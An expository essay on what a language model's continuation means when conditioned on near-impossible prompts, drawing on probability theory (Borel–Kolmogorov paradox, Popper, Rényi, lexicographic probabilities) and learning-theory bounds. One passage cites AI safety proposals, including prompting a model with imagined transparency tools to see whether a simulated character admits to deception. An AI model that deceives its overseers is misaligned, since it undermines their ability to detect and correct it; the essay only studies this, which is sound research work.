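# Conditioning Predictors on Events of Near-Zero Prior Probability

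## What it means to ask a predictor about something almost impossible

Conditioning a predictor means taking some evidence as given and asking for the probabilities of everything else. With a language model, people usually do this by writing a prompt, a piece of text for the model to continue. The prompt can describe anything, including things that have never happened. For example, it might be a news report that radio astronomers have confirmed a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation. According to the report, a second observatory has picked up the signal with different instruments, the discoverers have informed the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and governments are consulting on whether to reply. The report breaks off there, and the model has to write the rest.

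The procedure in this imaginary report is realistic because it follows the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), but nothing like the event itself has been recorded. Astronomers have yet to find concrete signs of any life beyond Earth, let alone of technology (Starr, 2026, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*). A model still has plenty of text about contact to learn from. One article, *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026), covers the new protocol, the committee's worries about deepfakes and a Steven Spielberg film about alien visitation. *Beyond The Beacon* (Cowing, 2026) presents scholars' speculation about how states and companies would compete after a detection. So the model will certainly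 produce a continuation, and it will probably read well. Whether anyone should believe it depends on what it means to condition on nearly impossible evidence, and on where the answer comes from when the training data don't cover the case.

### The vocabulary of conditioning

A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what came before. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a language model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. To generate text, software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model is a language model that has been trained only in this kind of prediction, before any of the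 later training that turns it into a chat assistant.

Conditional probability has a textbook definition, the ratio formula:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

If 2% of news stories mention a telescope and 1% mention both a telescope and a budget cut, then a story that mentions a telescope has a 50% chance of also mentioning a budget cut.

When A is a hypothesis about what produced a piece of evidence B, the prior is the probability of A before seeing B, the likelihood is the probability of B if A is true, and the posterior is the probability of A after seeing B. ECOticias' *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (2026) describes a narrow radio tone that China's FAST radio telescope detected near the red star K2-155 and that survived the early filters. As an invented example, we can assume that one such tone in a million comes from aliens (the prior),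 and that the filters pass half of alien tones but only one in a thousand tones from interference on Earth (the likelihoods). A tone that has passed then comes from aliens with probability about 1 in 2,000 (the posterior). The evidence has made the hypothesis 500 times more probable, but interference is still much more likely. The clues in the real case also point to interference.

For text, the chain rule breaks the probability of a whole passage into a product of next-word probabilities:

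$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

The probability of "aliens call back" is the probability of "aliens", times that of "call" after "aliens", times that of "back" after "aliens call".

Two more terms concern training. Theorists treat the training text as a sample from some probability distribution over texts, the training distribution p. The trained model has probabilities of its own, the learned distribution q. KL divergence measures how badly q predicts samples from p:

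$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If a model gives heads a 90% chance on a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.51 nats per toss. A nat is a unit of surprise, and an outcome with probability p has −ln p nats of surprise. Even a perfect model would average 0.69 nats per toss because the coin is random, so training can remove only the additional 0.51. Each text x in the divergence is weighted by p(x), so texts that the training distribution almost never produces hardly affect the total.

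Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Given 2, 4, 8, a learner that favours doubling predicts 16, and a learner that favours steadily growing gaps predicts 14. Researchers can measure such a preference by testing how a model extrapolates from very little data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a probe of this kind, which applies a model to many small datasets and compares its extrapolations with those of an ideal reference. For a model trained on orbital trajectories, the reference extrapolates from the quantities in Newton's mechanics.

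### Every long text is improbable

Every long text has a tiny probability, so the contact report's tiny probability can't be the trouble with it.

In the n-gram chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a simple model of restaurant queries gives the ordinary sentence "I want English food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.00003. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 1,000-token text a probability of about 1 in 20, or 3 nats of surprise, the whole text has probability e^−3000, or about 10^−1303. Standard computer arithmetic rounds anything below roughly 10^−324 to zero. Jurafsky and Martin give this kind of underflow as the reason for adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

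A model can still continue a text that is almost impossible. In the ratio formula, the tiny probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the text so far has probability 10^−1303 and the text plus a particular next word has a twentieth of that, the word's conditional probability is 1/20, an ordinary value. A language model outputs the 1/20 directly, without performing the division.

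Measurements support this. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that 31% of three-word sequences in ordinary Wikipedia text held out of the training set never occurred in that set. Among sequences of more than six words generated by the models of that time, nearly all were new. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) tested Llama-3, an open model from Meta, on news articles from December 2025, after its training had ended. A compressor built on the model needed 0.75 bits per character, against 2.58 for Zstd, a standard compression program that only exploits repeated strings. Text that is predicted better takes fewer bits to store, so the model predicted the articles far better than Zstd did, even though a 4,000-character article has a probability of about 10^−903 at that rate.

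New text is somewhat harder to predict. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) tracked prediction quality on Wikipedia text month by month. The original LLaMA and its successor Llama-2 did about equally well on text from the period that both had trained on. LLaMA then got sharply worse after its training cutoff, while Llama-2 held steady until its own, later cutoff. This suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from new facts rather than new strings of words.

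A report's raw probability is a poor guide to whether a model will break down on it. Suppose the premise of alien contact adds 15 nats of surprise to a report, making it about three million times less probable than a similar report on a routine subject. Five extra ordinary tokens at 3 nats each have the same effect. A contact report of 1,000 tokens is then as improbable as a routine report of 1,005 tokens, and we wouldn't expect a model to break down because a routine report was five tokens longer.

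How well a predictor continues an unprecedented context depends on whether the features that decide the continuation have precedent in the data. The oldest language models show this clearly because their designers chose the features by hand. To predict the word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", one could count how often each word has followed that exact phrase, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, any particular context may never have occurred before. A bigram model therefore drops everything except "beautifully", which has occurred many times. The assumption that only the last word matters is crude, but it lets the model treat an unprecedented context as a familiar one. A large neural network relies on subtler assumptions of the same sort, which it learns during training.

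One could try to measure precedent as distance from the training data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model in use almost never meets the exact contexts it was trained on. It defines how far a prompt lies from the nearest training sequence and studies how well predictions hold up outside the training set. Choosing the right distance is hard. Hamming distance, one of the paper's examples, counts the positions at which two sequences differ. By that count, "astronomers have now confirmed the signal" and "astronomers have now retracted the signal" are only one step apart, though they call for very different continuations. A distance that tracked precedent properly would have to weigh the features that matter for the continuation, which is what the model itself has to learn to do.

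### Zero, rare and unprecedented

"Almost impossible" covers three situations that call for different treatment.

Sometimes the evidence has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a toy language in which every text is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "aaabbb". No text in this language can begin with "abaa", so that prompt lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of texts with probability above zero. The ratio formula then gives zero divided by zero, so there is no true continuation for a model to get right or wrong. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, define a language model's conditional distribution only for prompts with probability above zero. A trained network given "abaa" still outputs probabilities for the next letter. Probabilities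 of exactly zero occur mostly in artificial languages, since people can and do write almost anything, and Reizinger and colleagues call vanishingly small probabilities the more realistic case.

Other evidence is rare but closely resembles cases in the data. One example is a report of a narrowband signal, strong enough to pass the early filters, from a star that no one has yet searched. That exact report has never existed, but similar false alarms have, such as the one near K2-155. They usually cause excitement until a second look traces the signal to a source on or near Earth. A model that continues the report this way is drawing on cases that share the features that determine the outcome. It may get the details wrong, but the data give it a basis for predicting the general course of events.

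An event is unprecedented if no case in the training data shares the features that determine what follows. Confirmed contact is a clear example. Its probability under the training distribution is above zero, so the ratio formula gives a definite answer, but the data contain almost nothing from which to learn that answer.

Whether an event counts as unprecedented also depends on the question asked about it. The next paragraph of the contact report may well be easy to predict, because press conferences follow a pattern and the International Academy of Astronautics has set out who should receive the verification report, how the discoverers should store their data, and that no one should reply before international consultations. It is harder to predict whether governments and private owners of transmitters would obey that last rule for a year, because no one has ever been in a position to break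 it. A model can move from the easy question to the hard one in the middle of a paragraph, and a reader won't be able to tell from the prose where that happens.

### Two different failures

People want such predictions for practical reasons. Forecasters care most about shocks that have not happened yet. Researchers who build simulated societies out of language models would like to expose them to conditions that no real society has faced. Others hope to get useful research by asking models about imagined futures. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, in 2050, as part of a proposal for getting useful work out of advanced models safely. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models* considers a prompt in which an AI company has developed perfect transparency tools,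 to see whether a simulated character would then admit to deception. The post assumes that the model remains a good model of the world whatever the prompt.

That assumption can fail, because an imperfect predictor may give an answer that its data do not support. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) describes this problem for statistical models in political science. When a researcher asks a "what if" question far from the available data, even a model that fits those data well can return a conclusion that rests largely on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions". The paper also proves that the further an inference lies from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. In a language model, the inductive bias of the training method has the same role as those modeling assumptions, except that no one wrote it down. Smoothing, the practice of reserving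 some probability for cases that never occurred, is an early and explicit version of such an assumption.

Even if the assumption holds and the predictor is perfect, it may give the right answer to a question the user did not mean to ask. The user wants to know what would happen after contact, but the prompt supplies a text that reports contact. Wagner and Abend distinguish the probabilities of texts from the probabilities of events. These differ even in trivial cases. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that a user can condition a model only on observations, never directly on the facts behind them. The model's continuation therefore reflects whatever states of the world would most probably have produced those observations.

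For the contact report, those states include genuine contact, but also someone writing a novel, publicizing a film, staging a hoax, or testing how a model would respond. Suppose a perfect predictor gives genuine contact a prior of one in a billion and a film campaign a prior of one in a million, and both are equally likely to produce this exact text. The campaign is then a thousand times more probable as the source, so the predictor is correct to predict mostly publicity copy.

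Better training should reduce unsupported answers, at least where the extra data contain relevant cases. It would not fix the mismatch between the user's question and the prompt, and it could make that worse, since a better predictor is better at detecting a fake news report. The two failures can produce the same output. For example, the model might continue the report with a retraction that attributes the signal to a faulty receiver. An imperfect model might write this because every such story in its training data ended that way, while a perfect one might write it because an error really was the most probable explanation given the prompt.

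## Probability theory: conditional probability when the evidence has probability zero

A prompt with probability zero under the training distribution is the extreme case of conditioning without data. Probabilists have argued about how to condition on such evidence since the nineteenth century, and much of what they found applies to language models.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, use the prompt "bbaab", which is impossible in the earlier toy language of a's followed by equally many b's. Let B be the event that a text begins with "bbaab", and A the event that its sixth letter is an a. The ratio formula again gives 0/0. Rearranged as the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), it becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). The unconditional probabilities therefore leave the conditional one completely undetermined,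 as Myrvold (2014) points out in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*.

Conditional probability is usually left undefined when the evidence has probability zero, but events with probability zero can happen. If an infinitely fine dart lands uniformly at random on the interval from 0 to 1, each point has probability zero, yet the dart hits one of them. No assignment of probabilities can give every point a positive probability. For any n, at most n mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many outcomes can have a positive probability, and the interval has uncountably many points. Any exact measurement of a continuous quantity is evidence of this kind, and statisticians regularly condition on such measurements.

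### Is the ratio formula a definition?

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula can't be what conditional probability means, because conditional probabilities exist in cases where the ratio doesn't. Given that the dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely 1/2. The probability of any possible event given itself is surely 1. The ratio can also be missing when no probability is zero. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, and we know this even if we have no idea who Joe is and no probability that he will toss it. Hájek concludes that the ratio is only a constraint on conditional probability, which must equal the ratio when both unconditional probabilities exist and the denominator isn't zero. He thinks conditional probability should be the basic notion,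 and unconditional probability the special case in which the evidence is a necessary truth.

Myrvold replies that the "obvious" answers in the zero cases come from assumptions we add ourselves. Let X be the position of the dart and Y its square root. X is 1/4 or 3/4 exactly when Y is 1/2 or about 0.866. Equal tiny intervals around the two values of X are equally probable, which suggests that the dart landed on 1/4 with probability 1/2. But Y is more likely to be large than small, and equal tiny intervals around its two values have probabilities in the ratio 1 to 1.73, which suggests a probability of 1/2.73, or about 0.37. We can restore 1/2 by assuming that any two points are equally likely once we know that the outcome is one of them. But if the distribution has a sharp peak at 1/2, the same assumption makes 9/10 as likely as 1/2, even though 9/10 is far from the peak.

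Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, takes a middle position. He accepts that infinite cases such as the dart require something beyond the ratio, but rejects another group of Hájek's examples, in which the evidence has already been ruled out. In one of these, someone has learned that a coin landed heads, and the question is what probability they should give to its having landed tails, given that it landed tails. People use conditional probabilities to update beliefs, measure how well evidence supports a hypothesis and choose actions, and none of these uses involves a possibility they have permanently ruled out.

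I think Myrvold's reply doesn't refute the coin example, so Hájek is probably right that the ratio formula doesn't capture the whole concept of conditional probability. But the reply does undermine the idea that conditional probabilities given evidence of probability zero are already fixed and we only have to find them.

### A point on a half-meridian

The best-known demonstration is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a globe, with each region's probability proportional to its area. We learn that the point lies on the Greenwich half-meridian, the line of longitude that runs from pole to pole through London. How likely is it to lie within 30 degrees of the equator?

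The line has no area, so the ratio formula gives 0/0. A natural remedy is to apply the formula to a thin region around the line and let the region shrink.

One such region is a wedge, which contains every point within a small angle δ of longitude on either side of the line. On a globe of radius 1, the area of a wedge between two latitudes is 2δ times the difference between their sines, so

$$P = \frac{2\delta\,(\sin 30^\circ - \sin(-30^\circ))}{2\delta\,(\sin 90^\circ - \sin(-90^\circ))} = \frac{1}{2}$$

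The angle δ cancels, so the answer is 1/2 for every wedge, however thin.

Another is a strip of the same width w all the way along. The 60 degrees of latitude around the equator make up a third of the line's 180 degrees, so for a thin strip

$$P \approx \frac{w \times \pi/3}{w \times \pi} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the approximation becomes exact as w shrinks to zero.

Both regions shrink to the same line, but the answers differ because a wedge narrows toward the poles while a strip has the same width throughout. On a globe the size of the Earth, a wedge covering one degree of longitude is about 111 km across at the equator, 56 km at 60 degrees north, and zero at the poles.

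The answer we should use depends on how we learned that the point was on the line. If an instrument reports longitude to the nearest arc second, we learn that the point is in a thin wedge. If a detector picks up the point within ten metres of a cable laid along the line, we learn that it is in a strip. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Émile Borel insisted on a description of the measurement detailed enough to identify real events with positive probability.

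The paradox also arises without spheres. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) repeats a known example with two independent quantities that both follow the standard bell curve. We learn that the two are equal. If we express this as their difference being 0, the first quantity's density is highest at 0, and it falls between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability 0.52. If we express it as their ratio being 1, the density at 0 is zero and the same probability drops to 0.22.

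Trésor and Lukashchuk's remedy is to make a measure of distance part of the model. They define the answer as a limit that depends on how far each possibility lies from the evidence, and prove that this answer is unique for a given distance. With ordinary distance on the globe, the answer is 1/3. They acknowledge that someone still has to choose the distance, but the choice is now explicit and sometimes testable. In a controlled experiment where they knew the geometry of the measurement, an analysis that ignored that geometry gave probabilities that didn't match the actual frequencies.

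### Kolmogorov: conditioning on a variable

Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms of 1933 are still the standard ones, responded by changing what one conditions on. In this approach we never condition on the bare event that the point lies on the Greenwich line. We condition on the random variable L, the longitude, and get a whole family of answers, one for each value it might take. The family has to average out correctly. For every range S of longitudes,

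$$P(A \text{ and } L \in S) = \int_S P(A \mid L = \ell)\, dP(\ell)$$

A point is chosen uniformly at random on a globe, and we want the probability that it lies within 30 degrees of the equator, given its longitude. Half the globe's area lies in that band, and all longitudes are alike, so the natural solution gives 1/2 for each longitude. If we instead treat the same line of longitude as part of a great circle, and that circle as one of a family of parallel circles, the probability is 1/3. The paradox disappears because the two calculations answer different questions, which depend on the family of lines or circles used for conditioning.

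Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) defend ordinary Bayesian statistics in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*. They argue that a statistician who observes a waiting time conditions on the variable "waiting time" and then plugs in the observed value, so the paradox never comes up.

They also show that Kolmogorov's condition fixes the conditional distributions only up to changes on a set of values with total probability zero. In their example, the waiting time could be for a bus that arrives at an unknown average rate, and each possible waiting time y yields a probability distribution for that rate. Under their assumptions, a wait of 42 minutes gives a distribution with a mean of about 0.07 buses per minute. We could replace that distribution with one whose mean is 1 bus per minute and leave the distributions for all other waiting times alone. Because a wait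 of exactly 42 minutes has probability zero, every average over waiting times stays the same, and the altered family of distributions is as valid as the original.

This is harmless for a statistician, since the data will almost surely avoid the altered values. But that guarantee only covers evidence drawn from the distribution itself. It doesn't cover a value of probability zero that someone picks deliberately, as a person does when they type an impossible prompt.

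Requiring the conditional probabilities to vary continuously with y rules out the strange value at y = 42. Easwaran thinks this works where the underlying probability density is continuous, but sees no reason why the density should always be continuous.

Another drawback is that the answer now depends on the family as well as the evidence. Easwaran quotes the statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who found this unacceptable because a statistician who learns that two quantities are equal has to produce a distribution, and nobody has supplied a family. Easwaran answers that some family is always implicit in how the evidence arrived, and that this matters even in simple cases where the evidence has positive probability. Suppose that two of three prisoners will be executed, and one of them asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard names one. If the guard picks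 at random whenever both answers would be true, the asking prisoner's chance of survival is still 1/3, because the evidence is that the guard gave one of two possible answers. Considering only that two candidates for survival are left would wrongly give 1/2.

Philosophers disagree about what this dependence means. Rescorla, in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, treats it as a Frege case, like believing something about the morning star but not about the evening star, although both are Venus. Easwaran doubts this, because the two answers differ even for someone who knows that both descriptions pick out the same line.

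### Popper and Rényi: conditional probability first

Karl Popper's system does what Hájek recommends. It starts from a conditional probability for every pair of statements and obtains the unconditional probabilities from those. Its main axiom is a product rule that holds relative to any background C:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid B \text{ and } C) \times P(B \mid C)$$

A statement with probability zero can now serve as evidence like any other, but someone has to specify the probabilities conditional on it. In one of Easwaran's examples, A has probability 1/2, B has probability 0, and P(A | B) can be any number from 0 to 1 without violating an axiom. Contradictions remain useless as evidence because every statement and its negation both have probability 1 given a contradiction.

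Another problem arises if the answer is not allowed to depend on a family of events. Suppose we settle on 1/3 for the point on the half-meridian and, by symmetry, for every other line of longitude. Before we learn the longitude, the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2, but we know it will drop to 1/3 once we learn the longitude, whatever it is. A bookmaker could sell us a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the point is within 30 degrees, announce the longitude, and buy the ticket back for 33 cents, so we would lose 17 cents every time. Easwaran gives arguments of this type as a reason to prefer Kolmogorov's approach.

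Bruno de Finetti and Lester Dubins developed a theory in which every possible event can serve as evidence and has a single set of conditional probabilities. Dubins proved that such assignments exist, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, so in general nobody can write one down. The theory also gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events in a list add up to the probability that one of them happens. Myrvold gives a simple example in which this rule conflicts with symmetry. Suppose we learn that a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is rational. Symmetry suggests that each interval should keep a probability equal to its length, which gives each rational number probability zero. Since the rational numbers can be listed, countable additivity would make their total probability 0, but it has to be 1 because we know the number is rational.

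Alfréd Rényi also made conditional probability basic, but for a different purpose. In his theory the user chooses which events may serve as evidence. This allows a uniform distribution over the entire number line, for example. Such a distribution has no unconditional probabilities, but given that the number lies between 0 and 10, it lies between 0 and 1 with probability 1/10. Philosophers often mention Rényi and Popper together, but Easwaran notes that Rényi's later books add an axiom requiring permitted evidence to have positive probability given any permitted event that contains it. This excludes the zero-probability cases, so the later theory doesn't solve the problem they pose.

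### Ranked lists of distributions

A lexicographic probability is a ranked list of distributions, μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. To condition on some evidence, we apply the ratio formula to the first distribution in the list that gives the evidence positive probability, so the later distributions serve as fallbacks. When there are finitely many possibilities, Popper's conditional probabilities are equivalent to a ranked list of this kind. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2009) examines how far this equivalence extends to infinite cases, where it can fail.

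This is probably the most natural account for text, and it makes the remaining gap easy to see. Let μ₀ be the toy language, with its a's before its b's. Here are two possible fallbacks:

- μ₁ contains strings that have equally many a's and b's but in the wrong order, and it strongly favours short ones. After "bbaab", the next letter is almost certainly a, which evens up the count.
- μ₁′ contains ordinary texts with a stray "bb" in front. After "bbaab", the next letter has to be b, which completes "aabb".

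Both lists have the same first distribution, μ₀, so they assign identical probabilities to every text in the language. Training texts come only from μ₀, so collecting more of them would not help us choose between the fallbacks.

### What a network does with an impossible prompt

Some outcomes in a continuum must have probability zero, but all finite strings of letters can be listed and each given a positive probability. In a language like this one, prompts have probability zero because the rules exclude them, so "bbaab" is one of the ruled-out conditions that Easwaran would leave without an answer. A neural network, however, outputs next-token probabilities even after such a prompt.

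Those probabilities can be almost anything without affecting how well the network models the language. For a text that starts with b, the first factor in the chain rule is zero, so the product is zero whatever the later factors are. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten a's and b's, only six can begin a text in the language (ten a's, nine a's and a b, and so on down to five of each). A perfect model has to predict the next letter correctly after those six, but its predictions after the other 1,018 can be anything, just as one could change the answer for a 42-minute wait.

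A full set of next-token conditionals therefore determines a joint distribution over texts, but a joint distribution doesn't determine the conditionals. Many different sets of conditionals match the same one. Standard training only scores the probabilities that a network gives to training texts, so it can't tell these sets apart. Mészáros and colleagues accordingly warn that even a minimal loss on test data doesn't predict how a model will behave on prompts like "bbaab". (They suggest settling such cases with a preference for simple theories, modelled on Solomonoff's.)

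A network resembles one of Popper's systems in that its conditional probabilities are not derived from unconditional ones, obey the product rule along any sequence of tokens, and are defined even when the prompt is impossible. It also has the same weakness, because the rules of probability alone do not determine the values. A person would stipulate them in Popper's system, whereas in a network they are a by-product of the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure.

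If we approximate an impossible prompt by the nearest possible one, as with the half-meridian, the result depends on how we measure distance, just as it depended there on the choice between wedges and strips. Take the prompt "aabba". By Hamming distance, the nearest permitted openings are "aaaaa" and "aaabb", which both differ from it in two places. Neither is a complete text, so the continuation should add more letters. If we also allow deletions, the nearest is "aabb", which is one deletion away and is complete, so the text should stop. The first measure suits a copyist who misreads letters, and the second suits one who sometimes adds an extra letter. To choose between them, we have to ask how the prompt came to be written, as Borel asked how the measurement was made, and we can't tell that from the prompt alone.

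### The objection that networks never output zero

The last step of a real language model is a softmax, which exponentiates the network's score for each token and divides by the total. The result is always above zero, at least before rounding, so every prompt has a positive probability under the learned distribution and the ratio formula works. One could therefore argue that none of the above applies to these models.

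It does work, but the answer it gives is a property of the model. Suppose that the learned distribution is a mixture of the toy language and a fallback:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_0 + \varepsilon\,\mu_1$$

Given "bbaab", μ₀ contributes nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so ε cancels, however small it is, and the model continues exactly as μ₁ would. The KL divergence from the training distribution to q is −ln(1 − ε), so when ε is one in a billion, the fallback adds about a billionth of a nat per text to the expected loss. Replacing μ₁ with μ₁′ leaves that loss unchanged but changes the predicted next letter from a to b. The softmax guarantees that the model predicts something, but the training data had no influence on what it predicts.

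A better version of the objection is that in real text, unlike in the toy language, hardly any strings have probability exactly zero, so even a very strange prompt has a correct continuation. How closely training forces the model to match that continuation depends on the error bounds that learning theory can give for rare prompts.

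## Learning theory: how little training fixes after a rare prompt

Training pushes a base model to predict text well on average, but a model can do that and still make large errors after rare prompts. Suppose the KL divergence from the training distribution p to the learned distribution q is only 0.01 nats per text. The model has almost nothing left to learn by this measure, yet it may still produce gibberish after a prompt that begins one text in a billion.

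### Dividing the error by the probability of the prompt

Let x be a prompt and p(x) the probability that a text begins with it. If we separate the texts that begin with x from all the others, the chain rule splits the KL divergence into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = D_{\text{start}} + p(x)\,D_x + (1 - p(x))\,D_{\text{other}}$$

D_start is the error about how often texts begin with x, D_x is the divergence between the true and the learned continuations of x, and D_other is the divergence over all the other texts. None of these can be negative, so p(x) times D_x can't exceed the total. If the total is ε, then

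$$D_x \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p(x)}$$

With ε = 0.01 nats and p(x) = 10^−9, the bound is ten million nats, which is too loose to constrain the model in practice. A model that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a divergence of at most 11.5 nats per token, so it could produce about 870,000 tokens, or roughly six novels, without exceeding the bound.

The loss alone can't give a tighter bound, because a model can reach this one by being perfect on all other texts and making all its errors after x. Suppose one word is certain to follow x, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The model's loss on that word is 13.8 nats each time the prompt comes up, but this adds only about 0.00000001 nats to its average loss per text. The bound would fall to 1 nat only if the prompt began one text in a hundred.

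We can also measure error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let this distance be δ for whole texts, and let A be any event in the continuation, such as "the next paragraph reports a retraction". Then

$$p(A \mid x) - q(A \mid x) = \frac{p(A \text{ and } x) - q(A \text{ and } x)}{p(x)} + q(A \mid x)\,\frac{q(x) - p(x)}{p(x)}$$

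Both numerators are differences between probabilities of the same event, so neither is larger than δ. The total variation distance between the two distributions over continuations is therefore at most 2δ/p(x). By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats implies a δ of at most about 0.07, so the bound for our prompt is about 140 million. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this bound is only informative for prompts that begin more than 14% of all texts.

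These bounds assume that we know the model's error on the training distribution. In practice we have a finite corpus of N documents, in which x appears N × p(x) times on average. A corpus of a billion documents would contain our prompt once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't contain the prompt at all. A test set of a million documents would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing it, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the error too.

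### Rare strings and rare kinds of text

A news article of 4,000 characters can have a probability of around 10^−903, which makes the bound useless for any prompt of that length. Yet language models continue news articles quite well, so the bound seems to prove too much.

The guarantee is much stronger when averaged over many prompts. Take a set C of prompts of the same length, with total probability p(C). The errors after these prompts, each weighted by the probability of its prompt, still add up to at most ε, so the average error over the set is at most ε/p(C). If ε is 0.01 nats and one text in ten is a news article, the average error in continuing news articles is at most 0.1 nats, even though no individual article will ever recur.

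Averaging doesn't help with reports of confirmed alien contact. If they make up one text in a billion, the bound is again ten million nats. They are also news articles, but such a small share of them that a model could get every such report wrong with almost no effect on the average for news. So a low loss limits the average error on common kinds of text, even if each individual string is improbable, but gives no useful limit for rare kinds.

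It also protects the text that a model writes without a prompt. The research note *PCFG vs LLM* considers a model trained on a formal language, such as the earlier toy language or a programming language, and derives that its output is grammatical with probability at least e^−KL. Any probability the model assigns to ungrammatical strings leaves less for grammatical ones, which raises the loss. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, at least 99% of the output is grammatical.

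*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to much longer stretches of text. It proves that minimising the next-token loss, even approximately, yields output that no recurrent neural network of limited size can distinguish from training text within a window of k tokens. This is a strong result about typical output, but such a test compares averages, so an error confined to one text in a billion can change the result by at most about a billionth.

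### Different models with the same loss

Different models are non-identifiable when they fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. Reizinger and colleagues argue that language models are non-identifiable both exactly and approximately.

Exact non-identifiability occurs with prompts that have probability zero, such as "bbaab" in the toy language, because the loss does not constrain a model's predictions after them. The networks that Reizinger and colleagues trained on this language reached nearly the same test loss but behaved very differently after such prompts. The problem disappears if every finite prompt has positive probability, because then only a model that matches the training distribution exactly has zero divergence from it.

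In practice, however, training never brings the KL divergence to exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues therefore call a property of p ε-non-identifiable if some distribution without that property is within a KL divergence of ε from p. This is the ε/p(x) bound read in the other direction. If a property depends only on what follows rare prompts, a model can lose it and still have a very small KL divergence from p.

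Reizinger and colleagues conclude that learning theorists have sought guarantees that are too weak. Theorists have traditionally studied whether a model that fits its training data will also predict new data from the same distribution. Large language models already do this well, so Reizinger and colleagues would rather study which of the many models with near-perfect loss the training procedure will find.

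### What more data can settle

A predictor that keeps learning might eventually get the rare cases right. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem about this in 1962. Two Bayesians start with different probabilities, P and Q, for an endless sequence of observations, and both update on the same observations. Suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero. If P also gives probability zero to every event that Q gives probability zero, then both Bayesians assign probability 1 to this convergence.

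*Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that this condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. It is stricter than requiring both forecasters to give every finite sequence a positive probability. In an example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, one forecaster is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so their forecasts for the next toss stay 45 percentage points apart forever. A softmax also gives every finite string a positive probability, but this is not enough to ensure that two language models would converge.

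Even where the theorem applies, agreement can take a long time. QuantEcon also simulates two forecasters who keep an open mind but start out expecting about 11% and 89% heads, respectively. With coins drawn from the first forecaster's prior, the average distance between their forecasts of the future is still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The slowest cases are coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the second forecaster had considered extremely unlikely. A single observation can even increase disagreement. In a small example with five possible outcomes, the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.20 to 0.23.

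The theorem also covers only the history that happens. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, apply this kind of learning to repeated games and show that players whose initial beliefs are compatible with their opponents' true strategies learn to predict future play. But they need not learn what an opponent would have done after a move that nobody made. For example, a shop that never cuts its prices because it expects a price war may predict its competitor's behaviour perfectly for decades and still be wrong that a cut would start one.

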